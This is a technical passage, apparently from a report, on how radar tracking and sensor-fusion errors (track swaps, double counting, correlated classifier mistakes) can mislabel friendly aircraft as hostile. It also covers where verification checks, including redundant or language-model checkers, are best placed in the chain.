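If πβσ² stays at 0.05 and the errors at different scans are independent, the chance that a track gets through ten scans without a wrong reading is exp(−0.5), or about 61 percent. Mori and colleagues used a different measure, track purity, which is the percentage of a track's readings that come from the right object. Average purity in this example is 95 percent, the average of the ten single-scan probabilities of a correct reading.

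Neither figure gives the chance that the label is on the right aircraft. For example, a ten-reading track that takes one wrong reading in the middle and then recovers is 90 percent pure, and its label is still correct. If the track instead moves permanently to a neighbouring aircraft at the ninth reading, it is 80 percent pure but its label is wrong.

A purity score can hide a swap completely. In their tracking simulations, Mori and colleagues defined a track's true object as the one that supplied most of its readings. By that rule, a track with one reading from the hostile aircraft and nine from the cargo plane is a 90 percent pure track of the cargo plane. If the hostile aircraft's reading came first and gave the track its "hostile" label, high purity means that the label is consistently on the wrong aircraft.

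The recommendation depends on which aircraft carries the label at the end. Suppose the hostile aircraft flies beside the cargo plane for ten scans, the tracks have a 5 percent chance of swapping at each scan, and each swap lasts until the next. An even number of swaps leaves the label on the hostile aircraft, which happens 67 percent of the time. In the earlier example with 4,000 friendly aircraft and one hostile, this would lower the precision of a "hostile" label from 20 to 13 percent. If a clear visual sighting had made the label almost certain, its reliability would still fall from nearly 100 percent to 67, so a better camera at the moment of labelling would not help.

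Errors at successive scans are unlikely to be independent. A wrong reading pulls the next prediction towards the wrong object, which makes another mistake more likely, although a correct reading at the next scan can pull the prediction back. Mori and colleagues tried to model this effect and got no significant results. They tentatively concluded that it may be small in dense groups, because a reading has to be close to the right one to be mistaken for it. In sparse groups, mistakes are rare to begin with. They thought the effect might matter most at intermediate densities.

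*On the Effect of Data Contamination on Track Purity* (Ickowicz and Le Cadre, 2013) models tracking over whole batches of scans. An object flies in a straight line, and at one scan a false reading appears near its true position. The software fits a line through the readings twice, once with the true reading and once with the false one, and keeps the better fit. For long batches, the chance of choosing correctly depended heavily on how many false readings lay near the path, but hardly at all on when the false reading appeared. A tracker that looks back over many scans can therefore reject an isolated false reading but may still fail when false readings keep appearing near the path.

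Two aircraft can also be so close that the radar produces a single merged reading. Mori and colleagues counted these readings as impure, because an identification stage can rarely separate the two aircraft's contributions. Their purity predictions came close to the simulated results, but they ran each tracking case only once, so this part of their work has much weaker support than the single-scan formula.

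### One track at a time or all together

The formula assumes that the software considers all pairings together, which engineers call global assignment. A simpler method, nearest neighbour, assigns each track in turn the reading closest to its prediction. *Misassociation Probability in M2TA and T2TA* (Areta, Bar-Shalom and Rothrock, 2007) compares the two methods for a pair of targets about 140 kilometres from a radar, using 1,000 simulated trials for each case.

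| Distance between targets | Nearest neighbour wrong | Global assignment wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 5 metres | 50% | 41% |
| 17 metres | 40% | 24% |
| 52 metres | 6.5% | 1.6% |

At 52 metres, global assignment made about a quarter as many mistakes. Its advantage was small at 5 metres because the readings contained almost no information about which target was which.

Networks often have to match whole tracks as well as readings. *Multisensor Track-to-Track Association for Tracks with Dependent Errors* (Bar-Shalom and Chen, 2006) explains that limited bandwidth often prevents sensors from sending the fusion centre the detailed measurements behind their tracks, so they send only the tracks. A mistake in matching the ship's tracks to the land radar's can give one of the ship's tracks an identity that the land radar correctly established for a different object.

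Areta and colleagues also simulated this case, with two radars that had each tracked the same two targets for ten scans. When the targets were 35 metres apart, nearest neighbour paired the tracks wrongly 22 percent of the time and global assignment 10 percent. At 69 metres, the error rates were 2.8 and 1.5 percent. The mathematics is harder than for single readings because the two radars' errors are correlated. If an aircraft turns unexpectedly, both trackers fall behind in the same direction.

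Information about what the objects are can help to match them. *Improvement in Track to Track Association from Using an Adaptive Threshold* (2019) cites work by Ferry showing that adding data on an object's features always improved association. Farrell suggests using identity to rule out impossible matches when joining a new track to an old one. But if the software has mislabelled the cargo plane "hostile", the label makes the plane a better match for a hostile aircraft's old track. The old track's history then seems to confirm the label, but it isn't separate evidence, because the label helped to produce the match.

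Video trackers often use neural networks to compare how objects look from one frame to the next. When a track number moves from one object to another, researchers count it as an "identity switch". Comparing appearance helps to tell a red car from a white one, but it helps much less with two similar vehicles, particularly if one passes behind the other. An ordinary radar echo carries little information about appearance.

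### What the simulated sensors leave out

In the trials by Areta and colleagues, the radar detected both targets at every scan and produced no false alarms. For the track-matching trials, they also assumed that each radar had sorted its own readings perfectly. In a real network, each tracker's mistakes would add to the mistakes in matching the tracks.

The simulated errors were also random and of known size. Real radars can have systematic errors, which averaging more readings doesn't remove. A radar misaligned by a tenth of a degree shifts everything 140 kilometres away about 240 metres to one side, several times the distance between the targets in these trials. If aircraft are about 240 metres apart, the fusion software could match each one to its neighbour and repeat the mismatch at every scan.

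Aircraft also aren't spread at random. Airliners follow corridors, military aircraft fly in formation, and an enemy may fly close to a civilian plane on purpose. Ickowicz and Le Cadre note that an opponent can also use decoys to create close false readings. A swap rate calculated from average density will be too low against an opponent who does this.

The models don't cover some failures. Patriot batteries lacked track correlation with other systems in 2003, and the test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe in 2018 ran software that lost an object's track history when it changed the object's label. To measure the swap rate of a working system, testers need an independent record of each aircraft's position, such as its own navigation log, and they can rarely get one for hostile aircraft.

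### Postponing or averaging the decision

Unlike the trackers described so far, two older and widely used methods do not commit to one pairing at every scan. *Track Coalescence and Repulsion in Multitarget Tracking* (Kropfreiter, Meyer and colleagues, 2023) explains how these methods work and why each has a characteristic failure.

Multiple-hypothesis tracking postpones the decision. When the cargo plane and the hostile aircraft meet, the software keeps several possible histories, such as one in which they crossed and one in which they turned away from each other. It uses the next few scans to find the most probable history. If the aircraft fly at different speeds, for example, a few more readings can show which one went where. The number of possible histories grows exponentially, so the software discards unlikely ones and considers only a sliding window of recent scans. When a scan reaches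 the end of the window, the software makes a decision about it that later evidence can't change.

Joint probabilistic data association instead calculates the probability of every possible pairing at each scan and updates each track with a weighted average of the results. A reading that probably belongs to a neighbouring track therefore moves the track only a little. This avoids committing to a wrong pairing, but the method processes only one scan at a time and can't revisit earlier ones.

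Averaging can make nearby tracks merge, which is called track coalescence. If two aircraft fly side by side, each track takes a share of both aircraft's readings, so both tracks drift towards the middle. Kropfreiter and colleagues point out that if the tracker's predictions for two targets become identical, its updated estimates will be identical too. The software then has two track numbers but cannot tell which aircraft each one belongs to.

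Multiple-hypothesis tracking tends to push nearby tracks apart, which is called track repulsion. Imagine two targets on a line, each with one noisy reading. The software gives the left-hand reading to the left-hand target and the right-hand reading to the other. Sometimes noise has reversed their order, and the software, unaware of this, always interprets the readings as coming from targets that stayed on their own sides. If the targets are a distance d apart, in units of the sensor's standard deviation, the average distance between their estimated positions is

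d + 2[exp(−d²/4)/√π − d·Φ(−d/√2)]

Two targets one unit apart therefore appear 1.4 units apart on average. The error grows as the targets get closer. Considering more hypotheses doesn't remove it, because it comes from choosing the single most probable answer.

The worst result of repulsion for identification is that crossing tracks tend to "bounce". The aircraft cross, but their tracks approach and then separate without crossing, so each aircraft ends up with the other's label. The method that postpones its decision to avoid swaps can therefore be biased towards a swap when two aircraft cross.

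Kropfreiter and colleagues recommend a newer method based on belief propagation, which approximates the averaging over all pairings by passing probabilities between connected parts of the problem. It can handle many more targets, and in four simulated scenarios it showed no repulsion and much less coalescence than the older averaging method. These are good reasons to prefer it for estimating positions, but a tracker can represent uncertainty about position properly while the confidence attached to the track's label stays the same, unless other software lowers it.

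### Carrying the doubt into the identity

Farrell, at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, shows how to weaken the label by calculating the blended identity that both tracks should carry after a crossing. Suppose the evidence before the crossing gives the first track a 90 percent chance of being civil and 10 percent of being military, and the second the reverse. After the crossing, older systems either mark both tracks "unknown", which discards everything learned so far, or leave both labels unchanged. If it is no longer clear which aircraft is which, an unchanged label has a 50 percent chance of being on the wrong one.

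Farrell's method combines the two sets of evidence with an "or" rule, under which each track has either the first identity or the second. It uses degrees of belief, and can assign belief to a group of possibilities without dividing it among them. In the example, 82 percent of the belief goes to "civil or military", 9 percent to "civil" and 9 percent to "military". Dividing the undecided part evenly gives each track a 50 percent chance of being civil and a 50 percent chance of being military. The software then reports the broader class, "aircraft", which is true of both.

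New evidence can restore the detail. If a sensor later gives the second track a 90 percent chance of being military, the combined estimate returns to 90 percent, but it now rests on the new evidence alone because the crossing erased the value of the earlier identification. If the tracks had never crossed, and the old and new evidence were independent, the estimate would have been about 99 percent.

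The software determines when to apply the rule using a "track segment graph", a compact history of when tracks were separate and when they were too close to distinguish. It measures the difference between the tracks' positions and velocities relative to the uncertainty in them. It labels the tracks ambiguous when the square of this scaled difference falls below 10.6, and separate again only when it rises above 12.6. The gap between the thresholds stops the label from switching back and forth.

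The graph also helps with evidence that arrives late. In Farrell's example, a sensor takes an image at minute 70, tracks A and B become ambiguous at minute 140, and the image reaches the software at minute 150. The software finds the tracks that were distinct at minute 70, matches the image to track A, and carries the evidence forward through the ambiguous period. The image of A therefore also changes the identity estimate for B.

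The "or" rule treats every ambiguous encounter alike. If the chance of a swap were only 5 percent, a weighted average would lower a 90 percent identification to 86 percent, while the rule lowers it to 50 percent. Two tracks that stay just outside the threshold keep their labels with no loss of confidence, even if small risks of a swap add up over many scans. A tracker that estimates the probability of each pairing could supply the weights, so that confidence in an identification would fall in proportion to the risk.

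The recommendation software also has to accept less specific labels. After the cargo plane's encounter with a hostile aircraft, Farrell's method might report it only as "aircraft". If the recommendation software has only the five labels in Ralston's example, it has to choose one of them. Choosing "unknown but assumed enemy" would turn the tracker's uncertainty back into suspicion of both aircraft.

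## Fusing reports that are not independent

Even if every track stays on the right aircraft, the fusion stage can become too confident about an aircraft's identity. Suppose the ship's radar mistakes the cargo plane for a hostile type. The ship sends this identification to the land station and to a patrol aircraft. Each adds it to its own picture and reports the plane as hostile over the network. The ship's fusion software now has three "hostile" reports, and if it treats them as independent, it counts one radar reading three times. Engineers call this double counting, or data incest.

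Most fusion formulas assume that errors are independent. Graf (2026) writes in *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* that this assumption "fails routinely" in collective systems, where several machines observe the same world.

### The smallest network that double counts

Stone Soup's *Avoiding Data Incest*, a tutorial for a library of tracking software, builds the problem from two sensors and two fusion nodes:

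```
Sensor 1 ───────────────► Fusion node 1
    │                          ▲
    └───► Fusion node 2 ───────┘
               ▲
Sensor 2 ──────┘
```

Node 1 receives readings from sensor 1 both directly and through node 2, which combines them with readings from sensor 2 and sends on the resulting tracks. Nothing in those tracks indicates that node 1 already has half of the data used to produce them.

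The tutorial simulates three moving targets for 60 seconds, then repeats the run without the link from sensor 1 to node 2. The sensors supply the same measurements both times, but node 1 reports a lower average uncertainty with the link. The tutorial warns that a naive observer might mistake this sign of overconfidence for better performance.

That conclusion is probably right, but a single simulation run doesn't establish it, and the tutorial never compares the tracks with the targets' true positions. The software also merges tracks by a cautious rule that gives independent data less than full weight. With the triangle in place, node 2 combines both sensors' readings directly, without this rule, so some of the lower uncertainty at node 1 may be real.

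Suppose two sensors produce estimates with independent errors, each with a variance of 1. The best combination is the plain average, which has a variance of 1/2. If node 1 counts sensor 1 twice, it computes (2x₁ + x₂)/3 and reports a variance of 1/3. The actual variance is (4 + 1)/9, or 5/9, so double counting makes the estimate slightly worse, and the reported variance is 40 percent too small.

### How repetition becomes confidence

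Suppose the ship's radar reading is 9 times as likely if the aircraft is hostile as if it is friendly (a likelihood ratio of 9). Starting from even odds, the reading gives a 90 percent chance that the aircraft is hostile. If the software counts the same reading three times, it multiplies the odds by 9³, or 729, and the chance rises to 99.9 percent with no new evidence. The table also shows the result when there are 4,000 friendly aircraft for every hostile one.

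| Times counted | From even odds | From odds of 1 to 4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 98.8% | 2% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 15% |
| 5 | 99.998% | 94% |

A low base rate gives some protection against one weak report, but five copies of that report are enough to outweigh it if the software counts them as independent. The software's estimate would then pass the 90 percent threshold from Ralston's example, even though the aircraft's real chance of being hostile is about one in 450.

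Suppose the fusion software receives two copies of one position estimate and treats them as independent. Averaging them gives the same estimate, so the true error is unchanged, but the software halves the stated variance. A stated standard deviation of 500 metres would fall to about 350 metres.

In a network with loops, the same readings can be counted again at every exchange. Radtke, Noack and Hanebeck simulated two nodes tracking one object in *Fully Decentralized Estimation Using Square-Root Decompositions*. One node measured position and the other velocity. They took turns sending each other their estimates, and the receiver restarted its track from the combined result, so each node's old readings kept coming back to it. Over 1,000 runs, the error of naive fusion, which ignores this dependence, began to diverge immediately.

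Two trackers can also have correlated errors without exchanging messages. Forsling, Noack and Hendeby (2024), in *A Quarter Century of Covariance Intersection*, list three causes of correlation: shared information, as in the examples above; interference that disturbs both sensors' readings; and unpredictable movement by the target, such as a sudden turn. They add that the effects of shared information and target movement blend over time, so software can't deal with them separately.

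### What false confidence does to the track

A tracker moves its estimate towards each new reading by an amount that depends on how uncertain the track is. If the track and the reading have equal variances, the tracker should move halfway. If it has counted the evidence behind the track ten times, as if it were independent each time, it will move only 9 percent of the way. This does little harm while the aircraft flies straight, because the prediction is good. When the aircraft turns, the track continues along the old course because each new reading corrects it too little.

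Forsling and colleagues show this with a simulated road junction, where a car and a truck each track a van and exchange their estimates. With naive fusion, the car's track of the van overshoots the turn. In 1,000 further runs, naive fusion was about as accurate as the alternatives for most of the route, but at the turn its error grew and its uncertainty estimate was far too low. A test on straight, steady traffic could easily miss the problem. Forsling and colleagues also note that if the vehicles exchanged estimates very rarely, even naive fusion might give roughly correct uncertainty estimates.

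An overconfident track also accepts fewer correct readings. Trackers usually ignore readings too far from the predicted position. Clark and Campbell, in *Integrating Covariance Intersection into Bayesian multi-target tracking filters*, give the usual test, which accepts a reading z if

(z − predicted reading)² / S ≤ γ

where S is the stated variance of the difference, including the sensor's own noise, and γ is a fixed threshold. (In two or more dimensions, S is a matrix.) Suppose engineers set γ so that a tracker working in two dimensions accepts 99 percent of correct readings. If S is half its true value, the tracker accepts 90 percent of them, and if S is a quarter of its true value, 68 percent. Double counting does not shrink the sensor-noise part of S, which limits the damage at first. But once the track has fallen behind in a turn, the correct readings may all lie outside the limit.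 The track then lapses or picks up a neighbour's readings, and the "hostile" label may end up on the wrong aircraft.

False confidence can also disable the protection that Farrell proposed against such swaps. If double counting halves the stated variance of both tracks, the squared distance between them, relative to their uncertainty, doubles. A true value of 7, which should mark the tracks as ambiguous, becomes 14, which is above his threshold for separate tracks, so the software does not lower the confidence of either label.

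### Why a ranked list makes it worse

If a sensor is noisy and the software describes the noise correctly, the reported probabilities fall. A recommendation stage that ranks aircraft by confidence will then move the doubtful ones down its list, and one with a cutoff will drop them. Noise causes some missed detections, but the later stage can allow for it, whereas false confidence puts mistakes at the top of the list.

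Suppose a sensor gives a "hostile" reading for 90 percent of hostile aircraft and 10 percent of friendly ones, a likelihood ratio of 9. If there are 4,000 friendly aircraft and one hostile one, about 400 of the friendly aircraft will produce the reading. For most of these, the software counts the reading once and reports a 0.2 percent chance that the aircraft is hostile. But for one in 20, the reading comes back through other platforms, so the software counts it five times and reports a 94 percent chance. Another sensor, with the likelihood ratio of 990 from the earlier example, correctly identifies the hostile aircraft, and the software reports a 20 percent chance. A list ranked by these percentages places 20 friendly aircraft above the hostile one, and a 90 percent cutoff keeps all 20 and removes the hostile one.

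If the software repeated every report equally often, the order would stay the same and only the probabilities would be wrong. In practice the number of repeats depends on how many connected platforms pass a report along, which has little to do with whether the aircraft is hostile.

### Keeping records of where data came from

The most direct remedy is to tag each original observation with an identifier, so that a receiver can discard anything it has already used. Without such tags, the information a node receives from others may include its own observations, as Linköping University's lecture slides *Sensor Fusion* (2010) point out. Tags would work well with the likelihood vectors that systems exchange under STANAG 4162, since each vector comes from one sensor result. They would be much less useful on a bare "hostile" label that already combines several results.

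Software that merges observations needs a record of each one and how much it contributed. Radtke and colleagues designed such a record for position estimates. Each node stores the separate sources of error in its estimate and sends them with it, so the receiver can calculate how far that estimate overlaps with its own. The stored data grows steadily, so a node can limit it by keeping exact records for the last few steps and making a cautious assumption about everything older. In a two-node test, a version of this compromise was more accurate than covariance intersection, the standard cautious method, and its stated uncertainty closely matched its real error.

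A channel filter records only what the two nodes on each link have already shared, and removes it before combining their estimates. If two reports each have a likelihood ratio of 9 and both rest on the same reading, the software multiplies them to get 81, then divides by the shared 9 to get 9. The method needs a network without loops. In Stone Soup's triangle, a filter on the link between the two nodes would have no record that sensor 1 had also sent its readings directly to node 1. Reinhardt, Noack and Hanebeck add in *On Optimal Distributed Kalman Filtering in Non-ideal Situations* that either the target's movements must be nearly predictable or the nodes must communicate at every step.

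Designers can also remove the loop, as Stone Soup does by cutting the link from sensor 1 to node 2. This requires no extra computation, but node 2's own estimates get worse, and if the remaining link from sensor 1 fails, no node receives its readings. Networks often have spare routes to survive such failures.

Exact methods can produce large errors when their assumptions are wrong. Reinhardt and colleagues tested one that keeps the tracks uncorrelated by having every node allow for all the other sensors in advance. They simulated 100 sensors and set the method to expect 20 failures. Only 15 failed, so the network had more data than expected. The average error in one coordinate was 3.833, compared with 0.123 for a central system using the same readings. They then derived a correction, but it requires knowing which sensors contributed.

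### Covariance intersection

Covariance intersection, which Simon Julier and Jeffrey Uhlmann introduced in 1997, needs no record at all. It combines two estimates x₁ and x₂, with variances V₁ and V₂, as follows:

1/V = ω/V₁ + (1 − ω)/V₂

x = V × [ω x₁/V₁ + (1 − ω) x₂/V₂]

The weight ω lies between 0 and 1, and the software usually picks the value that minimizes the stated uncertainty. For positions in two or three dimensions, the variances become covariance matrices, which also describe how errors in different directions are related. Naive fusion uses the same formulas without the weights.

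Covariance intersection prevents double counting because its weights, ω and 1 − ω, add up to one. The amount of information in an estimate can be measured as 1/V, where V is its variance. If the ship has information a + c and the land station has b + c, where c came from the same source, naive fusion gives a + b + 2c. Covariance intersection gives ωa + (1 − ω)b + c, which includes the shared part only once.

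The method is also safe for every other kind of correlation. Let the two estimates have standard deviations s₁ and s₂. The worst case is that their errors always point the same way and rise and fall together. The combined estimate then has a standard deviation of V × [ω/s₁ + (1 − ω)/s₂]. The square of a weighted average is never larger than the weighted average of the squares, so

V² × [ω/s₁ + (1 − ω)/s₂]² ≤ V² × [ω/s₁² + (1 − ω)/s₂²] = V

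Even in the worst case, the true variance is no larger than the stated one. Forsling and colleagues prove this for any number of dimensions.

*Conservative fusion of unbiased partial state estimates* (Trumpf, Zamani and Manzie, 2025) proves that no other rule of this linear type can do better if it must be safe for every possible correlation. Earlier work had shown this for two complete estimates. The new proof also covers estimates that each describe only part of an object's position and movement.

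The guarantee holds only if both original estimates are unbiased and neither understates its uncertainty. Covariance intersection can't correct a track that another node has already made overconfident by double counting, or one from a misaligned radar. It also assumes that the two tracks belong to the same aircraft. Clark and Campbell built the method into a tracker that allows for missing and false tracks and tests whether two tracks match. With equal weights, their test uses twice the variance that it would for independent tracks. This makes it less likely to reject a true match, but in a crowded sky it is also more likely to match tracks from different aircraft.

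The main drawback is that the method is too conservative. *State Estimation* (2026) explains that it treats its sources as totally correlated and can't exploit any independent information in them. If the ship and the land station have equally accurate estimates, with errors of the same size in every direction, combining them improves on neither. In one dimension, if one estimate has a variance of 1 and the other 4, the method keeps the one with a variance of 1.

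Covariance intersection does much better when the sources are accurate in different directions. Suppose one radar has a standard deviation of 100 metres east–west and 400 north–south, and the other has the reverse. Covariance intersection gives a standard deviation of about 137 metres in both directions. If the errors are independent, the best possible result is 97 metres. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, recommends the method when the correlations are unknown, for example when combining tracks from separate systems.

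Forsling and colleagues report that such extreme correlations are rare in practice, and several variants try to recover some of the lost accuracy. Split covariance intersection applies the caution only to the part of each estimate that might be shared. Inverse covariance intersection assumes that shared information is the only problem, and in the road-junction test it overestimated uncertainty less than the original method did. The largest ellipsoid method produced the most accurate uncertainty estimates, but it is guaranteed to be safe only in restricted cases.

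For identity, a similar rule raises each likelihood ratio to the power of its weight before multiplying. Three copies of a report with a ratio of 9, each with a weight of one third, then give 9 instead of 729. Three independent reports with that ratio also give 9, and the result can never exceed the strongest single report, which is a serious limitation when targets are rare. If there are 4,000 friendly aircraft for every hostile one, two independent sources with likelihood ratios of 990 would justify 99.6 percent confidence that an aircraft is hostile, but the rule gives only 20 percent. The rule's safety is also less certain for identity than for positions. Forsling and colleagues note that its general form counts shared information only once, but researchers haven't agreed on what a full guarantee would mean for that form.

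### Dependence that no record shows

These remedies work best when the dependence comes from a traceable message or observation. They help much less if the sources learned the same mistake. Suppose the ship and the patrol aircraft each have a camera and a neural network that classifies aircraft. The cameras take different pictures and the two systems never communicate, but both networks were trained on the same image collection, which has no pictures of this type of cargo plane and many of a military transport that resembles it. Both networks may label the plane hostile. Even a perfect record of data origin would not reveal the dependence, because it would show two observations from separate sensors.

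Even a small overlap in errors makes it much more likely that two networks will make the same mistake. Suppose each of two networks detects 99 percent of hostile aircraft and wrongly labels one friend in 1,000 hostile. If their errors are independent, both will mislabel about one friend in a million. If a tenth of the false "hostile" labels have a shared cause, both will mislabel about one friend in 10,000. The table assumes 4,000 friends for every enemy and independent misses.

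| Share of false "hostile" labels with a common cause | Precision when both networks say "hostile" |
|---|---|
| None | 99.6% |
| A tenth | 71% |
| Half | 33% |
| All | 20% |

To find out which row applies, testers need both networks' results on the same aircraft, because separate error rates don't show how often the errors overlap. If shared errors occur at a rate of one in 10,000, testers would need about 100,000 friendly aircraft to see even ten. If the test images come from the same collection as the training images, they will lack the same aircraft types, and the test will miss the shared mistake.

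Covariance intersection and its equivalent for identity don't solve this either. They are safe only if each source's stated confidence is right, and a network may give high confidence to a wrong identification of an aircraft unlike any in its training data. Forsling and colleagues list combining classification results from different sources among the problems research has only partly covered. Some researchers are trying to learn limits on correlation from data, but a limit learned on familiar aircraft may not hold for a new type. Training the networks on separately collected images and adding a sensor that works on a different principle should both help, but neither guarantees independence. A checker trained on the same data as the stage it checks has the same problem.

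Copied databases are a similar problem. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* lists the reuse of map data among the causes of unknown correlation, since two vehicles with the same map share its errors. A list of military sites works the same way. If three agencies copied an entry from a fourth, a search of all four returns four matching answers, and if the building has changed use since then, all four are out of date. (An outdated database label also features in accounts of the Minab school strike.)

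A record of origin would reveal the copying, but an entry may give only the date on which an agency added it to its database, which can make an old observation look recent. Covariance intersection cannot be used because it needs an uncertainty estimate for each report, and a bare entry gives none. Unless someone can trace the entries to separate observations, it is safest to count all the databases as one source, dated from the original observation.

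## Where a check should go: models of inspection and redundancy

A check between stages can stop an error before later software acts on it, but it takes time and can also stop correct outputs. Three numbers describe a check: the catch rate (the share of wrong outputs it stops, among those that reach it), the false-stop rate (the share of correct outputs it stops) and the time it takes per output.

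A catch rate means little without the false-stop rate, because any checker can catch more errors by stopping more items. In *Critical or Compliant* (2025), language models looked for omissions in chains of reasoning. With a generic instruction, they found 31 percent of the omissions and wrongly flagged 20 percent of the sound chains. An instruction based on a list of error types raised the catch rate to 79 percent at the same false-stop rate. An instruction aimed at omissions raised it to 90 percent, but the models then wrongly flagged half of the sound chains.

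A check multiplies the odds that an output is right by

(1 − false-stop rate) / (1 − catch rate)

The fraction is the share of correct outputs that get through divided by the share of wrong outputs that get through. It is about 1.2, 3.8 and 5 for the three instructions.

### A second identification of the same aircraft

In the example with 4,000 friendly aircraft and one hostile one, the identification stage labels on average 4 friends and 0.99 hostile aircraft "hostile", for a precision of 20 percent. Suppose a second system with the same error rates re-identifies every aircraft that has this label, and the label stands only if both systems agree. If their errors are independent:

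- friends still labelled hostile: 4 × 0.001 = 0.004
- hostile aircraft still labelled hostile: 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.98
- precision: 0.98 / (0.98 + 0.004) = 99.6 percent

Now suppose the second system repeats the first one's answer in one case in ten and is independent in the rest:

- friends still labelled hostile: 4 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.001) = 0.40
- hostile aircraft still labelled hostile: 0.99 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.99) = 0.98
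- precision: 0.98 / (0.98 + 0.40) = 71 percent

Tested alone, the second system still mislabels only one friend in 1,000. But it now catches 89.9 percent of the errors that reach it, down from 99.9 percent, because these are the errors it is most likely to repeat.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula. If two checkers have error rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then

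P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂))

Copying one answer in ten gives a ρ of 0.1. If both error rates are 0.001, the first term is one in a million and the second is about 100 in a million, so nearly all shared errors come from the correlation.

Correlation between errors matters less when errors are common. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 language models judge whether claims were true. Pairing models from different families lowered ρ from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With another way of reading the models' internal states, that share rose slightly. These models were wrong so often that many of their errors would have overlapped by chance. In the aircraft example, the same drop in ρ would remove more than a quarter of the shared false labels and raise precision from 41 to 49 percent.

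### Checking every track or only the alarms

Checking only the five or so tracks labelled hostile takes about five minutes at a minute each, compared with 67 hours for all 4,001 tracks. Checking only those tracks removes false alarms but can never find an enemy that the first system labelled friendly. A check can also wrongly remove a correct hostile label, so the chance that the hostile aircraft ends up without one rises from 1 to 2 percent.

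Searching the "friendly" labels for missed enemies would find very few, since only about one in 400,000 of these labels is wrong. If the second system checked them all, it would recover a missed enemy about once in 100 repetitions of the example, but would mislabel four more friends as hostile in every repetition.

The position of the check also matters. In this example, the recommendation stage proposes engagement for 95 percent of aircraft labelled hostile and 0.1 percent of those labelled friendly. The table compares the results of placing an independent second identification at different points in the chain.

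| Where the second identification happens | Checks | Friends proposed | Hostile proposed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 0 | 7.8 | 0.94 | 11% |
| Before recommendation, on "hostile" labels | 5 | 4.0 | 0.93 | 19% |
| Before recommendation, on all labels, with either system able to declare "hostile" | 4,001 | 11.6 | 0.95 | 8% |
| After recommendation, on proposals to engage | 9 | 0.008 | 0.93 | 99% |

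Nine checks at the end do much better than five in the middle because the recommendation stage makes about four false proposals from correct "friendly" labels, which an earlier check can't catch. But the late check has to identify the aircraft again from independent evidence, because a reviewer who only confirms that the proposal matches the record will approve every proposal that rests on a wrong label.

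### Inspection on a production line

Factory engineers have studied a similar problem since at least 1964, when Lindsay and Bishop published *Allocation of Screening Inspection Effort*. In their model, a product passes through a series of stages that each spoil a known share of items, and inspectors find every defect in the items they check and scrap the defective ones. Lindsay and Bishop showed that the cheapest plan is an extreme one. In the simplest case, inspectors check either every item at a given stage or none, because if inspecting one item saves money, so does inspecting the next identical one. Tracks labelled hostile and tracks labelled friendly are not identical in this sense, so it can make sense to check all of the first group and none of the second.

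*A survey of inspection strategy and sensor distribution studies* (Mandroli, Shrivastava and Ding, 2006), which updates a 1986 survey by Raz, describes the main trade-off. Inspecting only finished products costs less than inspecting between stages, but defective items caught between stages are cheaper to scrap, and the causes of their defects are easier to find.

Suppose a product goes through five stages, each of which costs $10 and spoils 1 percent of items, and a perfect inspection always follows the last stage. One extra inspection saves about 40 cents of wasted work per item if it comes after the first stage, 60 cents after the second or third, and 40 cents after the fourth. The savings are smaller after the first and fourth stages because few items are defective after the first and little work remains after the fourth. If an inspection costs more than 60 cents, it is best to inspect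 only at the end. If it costs less than about 10 cents, it is best to inspect after every stage. An early inspection saves more if the first stage causes most of the defects.

Inspectors in this example never make mistakes, and 32 of the 58 papers that Mandroli and colleagues classify share that assumption. Only 19 allow for both missed defects and wrongly rejected items. In one of these, *Optimal Location of Inspection Stations in a Multistage Production Process* (1974), Eppen and Hurst found that under the best policy, inspection at each stage is usually worthwhile in one range of conditions and not in another. Ballou and Pazer, in *The Impact of Inspector Fallibility on the Inspection Policy*, also considered "erratic" inspectors whose error rates vary, which probably describes a tired operator better than a fixed rate does.

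Time gets even less attention, with three of the 58 papers limiting how long inspection may take. Shetwan, Vitanov and Tjahjono (2011), in *Allocation of quality control stations in multistage manufacturing systems*, note that long inspections strain capacity and may cause more inspection errors. Adding checks to a line can therefore make the checks less accurate.

Engineers often use rules of thumb to decide where to inspect. *When to Inspect!* lists four from a 1994 review by K. Tang and J. Tang: inspect after steps likely to cause defects, and before steps that are costly, that a defective item could jam, or that would hide a defect. Such rules can mislead. In *Location of Quality Inspection Stations*, Peters and Williams (1984) tested five rules and found that how well several of them performed had no association with the condition that was supposed to make them work.

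The economics of a production line only partly apply to a chain of software, because running another stage costs almost nothing and an early check therefore saves little work. The rule about covered-up defects seems more useful, since fusion and hard decisions hide where evidence came from and how strong it was. Someone who wants to know whether three "hostile" reports share a source should check before the software merges them. The rule about costly steps favours another check just before engagement, because engagement cannot be undone.

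Factory models also commonly assume that customers recognise every defective product they receive. By contrast, a crew that shoots down a misidentified aircraft may not learn of the mistake for some time, if ever, so designers may get too little feedback to know whether their checks work.

### Why separate teams make the same mistakes

One way to get a second opinion is N-version programming, in which several teams write programs to the same specification and the system follows the majority. Extra versions used to be expensive, but language models have made them much cheaper, and Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people are experimenting with the idea again.

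Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why separate teams do not guarantee separate errors. Let θ be the share of all the programs that teams might write which fail on a particular input. If two programs are chosen at random, then across all inputs

P(both fail) = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

If failures were independent, only the first term would remain. The variance is zero only if every input is equally difficult, which Eckhardt and Lee thought unlikely in most applications.

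In the aircraft example, suppose 1 percent of friendly aircraft belong to an unusual type that each system mislabels 10 percent of the time, and neither system ever mislabels the rest. Each system still has a false-hostile rate of one in 1,000. But the chance that both mislabel a given friendly aircraft is 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 10,000, which is 100 times the figure for independent errors. Precision is again 71 percent, although neither system copies the other.

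Eckhardt and Lee calculated how such variation affects a majority vote. In one hypothetical case, the average program failed on two inputs in 10,000, and even the hardest inputs caused only 10 percent of programs to fail. The system needed 17 programs to get its failure rate below one in a billion, while the formula that assumes independent failures predicted five. If some inputs cause more than half of all programs to fail, adding programs can make the vote less reliable.

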